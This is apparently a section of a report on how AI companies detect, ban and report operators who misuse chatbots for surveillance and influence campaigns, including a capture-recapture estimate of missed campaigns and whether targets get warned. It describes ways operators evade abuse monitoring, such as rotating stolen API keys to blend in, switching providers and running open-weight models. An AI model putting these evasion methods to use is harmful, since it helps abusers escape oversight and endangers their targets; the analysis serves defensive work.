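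"Internal investigation" could mean that a classifier flagged a conversation, that an analyst searched for a known operator's habits, or that someone read a news story and checked whether the people in it used Claude. Only the first would show that automatic monitoring can find an unknown operator.

Tips have come from organisations that could see an operation's output. INPACT, the group behind the project *All Eyes on Wagner*, led Anthropic to the propagandist in the Central African Republic. OpenAI began investigating a Russian operation aimed at African readers after a lead from Meta, which owns Facebook. Another lead from Meta exposed accounts that posted on both sides of American political disputes, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an investigation that began with public, AI-generated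 social media posts and led to a fake expert institute that claimed to be based in Israel.

All of these operations published content. The operator targeting the newspaper doesn't, so a tip would have to come from the staff or from someone they asked for help. Neither company says that a target's complaint exposed any of the operations in the table, although a complaint may have done so where the entry is "not stated".

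Operators sometimes reveal who they are. One user in the case of the religious leaders told Claude they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. In a scam operation that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, people asking ChatGPT for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". These admissions helped the companies identify the operators, as similar admissions did with the three Iranian propagandists. The companies don't say that the admissions first drew their attention to the operators.

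Once investigators have identified one misused account, they can look for others linked to it. A Chinese contractor, GTG-14022, used Claude to write government briefings on dissidents and foreign media. Anthropic found a second group of the contractor's accounts because they shared infrastructure with the first. In a weapons case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team. The team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so a company reviewing those eight separately would have had no reason to suspect them.

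The reports rarely give the length of time each operator was active before the ban. Anthropic dates the bans in its surveillance section to between January and July 2026 and gives few other dates. The "several days" reported in the Syrian case covers only the conversations with possible informants.

We therefore can't compare these cases with mass abuse, though one case shows that mass abuse can also continue for weeks. The French agency's fake news sites published their nearly identical articles on 11 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards, so the network was apparently active for at least eleven weeks before the ban. Anthropic still calls this an early disruption because the sites had not yet built a real audience. A ban after eleven weeks could come too late for a reporter whose sources an operator was trying to identify.

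### Why these cases can't give a miss rate

Case reports show how many campaigns a company found, but its detection rate also depends on how many existed. Anthropic could publish the same report about finding ten surveillance operations if there were 12 in total, which would mean its safeguards were excellent, or 1,000, which would mean they were very poor.

Ecologists use a method called capture and recapture to estimate populations they can't count. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, they infer that they marked about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

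The same reasoning works with two lists of campaigns. Suppose that AI companies know of 40 targeted campaigns in a year, investigators working with victims know of 30, and three campaigns are on both lists. These numbers are invented. The companies have found three of the investigators' 30 campaigns, or 10%. If that is also their share of all campaigns, the total is

40 × 30 / 3 = 400

The two lists together contain 67 different campaigns, so another 333 would be unknown to both groups. The companies would have missed 360 of the 400, or 90%.

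The estimate depends heavily on the number of shared cases, which was three. With two, it would be 600 campaigns, and with four, it would be 300. Even if every assumption held, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 150 to 1,900.

The assumptions probably don't hold. The method requires companies and investigators to find campaigns independently, but investigators pass tips to companies, as INPACT did, and companies publish details that investigators can look up. If all three shared cases came from tips, they would be little evidence of how often companies find campaigns by themselves. Tips increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low.

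The method also assumes that every campaign is about equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 careless campaigns and an unknown number of careful ones that nobody finds. If the companies find 40 of the careless ones and the investigators find 30, chance alone would put about 12 on both lists. The estimate would then be 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, whether there were ten careful campaigns or 10,000. Many operators in the published cases were careless, so the estimate could be much too low.

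Other errors make the estimate too high. Many of the campaigns investigators see may not involve an AI company's service. If only ten of the investigators' 30 campaigns had used one, and these included the three shared cases, the estimate would fall to 40 × 10 / 3, or about 133. The companies' miss rate would then be about 70%.

The estimate also depends on someone recognising when the same campaign is on both lists. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Citizen Lab use their own names for operators, and one may know only a ChatGPT account while another knows only a phishing address. If three more campaigns were on both lists and nobody had noticed, the true overlap would be six and the estimate would be 200.

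Companies and investigators could avoid some of these errors by confidentially comparing their full lists of cases, agreeing on what counts as one campaign, and excluding cases that began with a tip. Published lists aren't enough because companies choose the most notable cases to publish. Even complete lists would omit campaigns that neither group could detect.

### What bans achieve

Anthropic bans the accounts it can link to an operator and, where it considers this appropriate, shares technical evidence, such as web domains and account names, with other companies or the authorities. After banning the account linked to S2T, it sent such evidence to partners who track companies that sell surveillance.

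This sharing can work, as when OpenAI told Anthropic about people returning to ChatGPT despite earlier bans and Anthropic then found the Kenyan operator who wrote political tweets in batches of 50. The case also shows how weak a ban by one company can be, since the activity had not stopped on either service. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that a Russian influence operation had come back after a ban, and that more operators seemed to be using several AI models. Anthropic expects the operator in Bangladesh, who had already used 29 accounts, to create more.

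Zohaib Ahmed, who heads Resemble AI, which sells deepfake-detection tools, told IT Brew that banned operators were moving from one provider to another. He has a commercial interest in saying that AI companies' own safeguards are not enough, but the published cases support him. One Russian operator whom OpenAI banned had also written image prompts for Google's Gemini.

The newspaper's operator could open an account with another service the same afternoon, though the output might be somewhat worse if the new model were weaker in the newspaper's language. Shared technical evidence would also do less to stop them than it does to stop a propaganda network with 70 websites, because the operator has no comparable set of sites for other companies to block. A false email address would be useful evidence, but the AI company may never see it.

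If an operator downloads an open-weight model, there is no account to ban. Some operators already run such models, as on the Malian surveillance platform. A Chinese military researcher whom Anthropic banned had connected targeting software to a model on an internal network. Bans may therefore be most useful early, while an operator still needs a leading model to build something.

Users can also get around a ban with stolen access. A French-speaking hacker targeted European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only other customers' stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. The hacker rotated the keys so that the requests blended in with those of the real owners. With Claude's help, the hacker built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people connected to one political movement. Sessions are harder to link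 to one operator when they use stolen keys than when they use multiple accounts, because each key is also used for an innocent customer's work. Cancelling a stolen key cuts off the hacker's use of it but may also interrupt that customer's work.

Publicly exposing an operation can sometimes disrupt it more than banning its accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* includes a Russian campaign in Latin America built around a fake research centre. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre employed local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and who wrote much of its material themselves. Banning the ChatGPT accounts would not have stopped those employees, but they might stop if they learned from OpenAI's report who was behind the centre.

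### Whether anyone tells the targets

Targets could also protect themselves if they knew about a campaign. In a case involving data theft and extortion by suspected members of the ShinyHunters group, Anthropic says it contacted victims as well as authorities and industry partners. For its surveillance cases, it mentions sharing information with partners and authorities, but never with the people the operators were watching. OpenAI's reports on the Chinese operators don't mention warning the targets either.

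Other technology companies do warn people. Google has told users about suspected government-backed attacks since 2012, and Apple has sent similar notices about spyware since 2021. In 2019, WhatsApp contacted about 1,400 people who had been targeted with Pegasus, a commercial spyware product. These notices usually don't name the attacker, but they give people a reason to have their devices examined.

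Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a comparable programme in its case reports. Google has both parts of such a programme, because it makes Gemini and warns Gmail users. It has already linked one group's research using Gemini to later phishing, so it could in principle warn people after the research and before the first email arrives. It is unclear whether Google has ever done so.

Warning targets would be harder for an AI company than it is for Apple. Apple can notify the account under attack, while Anthropic may have only a name mentioned in a user's conversation. It would have to find the right person, who might mistake an unexpected email about surveillance for phishing. The company could also misjudge the user's purpose. If the user were a reporter researching a minister, warning the minister would expose the reporter.

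Warning a target can be dangerous even when the company is right about the threat. If Anthropic had written to the ten Chinese citizens on the police academy user's list, the police might have intercepted the messages and treated contact with an American company as further evidence against them. The operator might also have learned of the warning and changed methods. These risks are much smaller for some other targets. Anthropic knew that one operator was planning a campaign against the *Uyghur Post*, a news outlet with public contact details, and that another had files on 18 members of the European Parliament.

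Publishing a report can warn a few targets. Li Ying and Hui Bo could read in OpenAI's February report how operators had tried to target them. But OpenAI mentioned others only as unnamed dissidents, and Anthropic didn't publish the names of the hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora whom an Iranian operator had profiled. Naming these people publicly would have helped anyone else looking for them. Reports also come out after the company has banned the accounts, sometimes months later.

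The company could instead pass a private warning through an organisation that the targets already trust, such as Access Now, whose staff could confirm that the warning was real and judge how to reach someone safely. Once warned, the exile newspaper's editor would know to distrust the doctoral student, and could send the student's emails to the company to match against other accounts. Access Now wouldn't be the right channel for warning a person in hiding from a former partner. That warning would need to go through a domestic violence organisation or the police.
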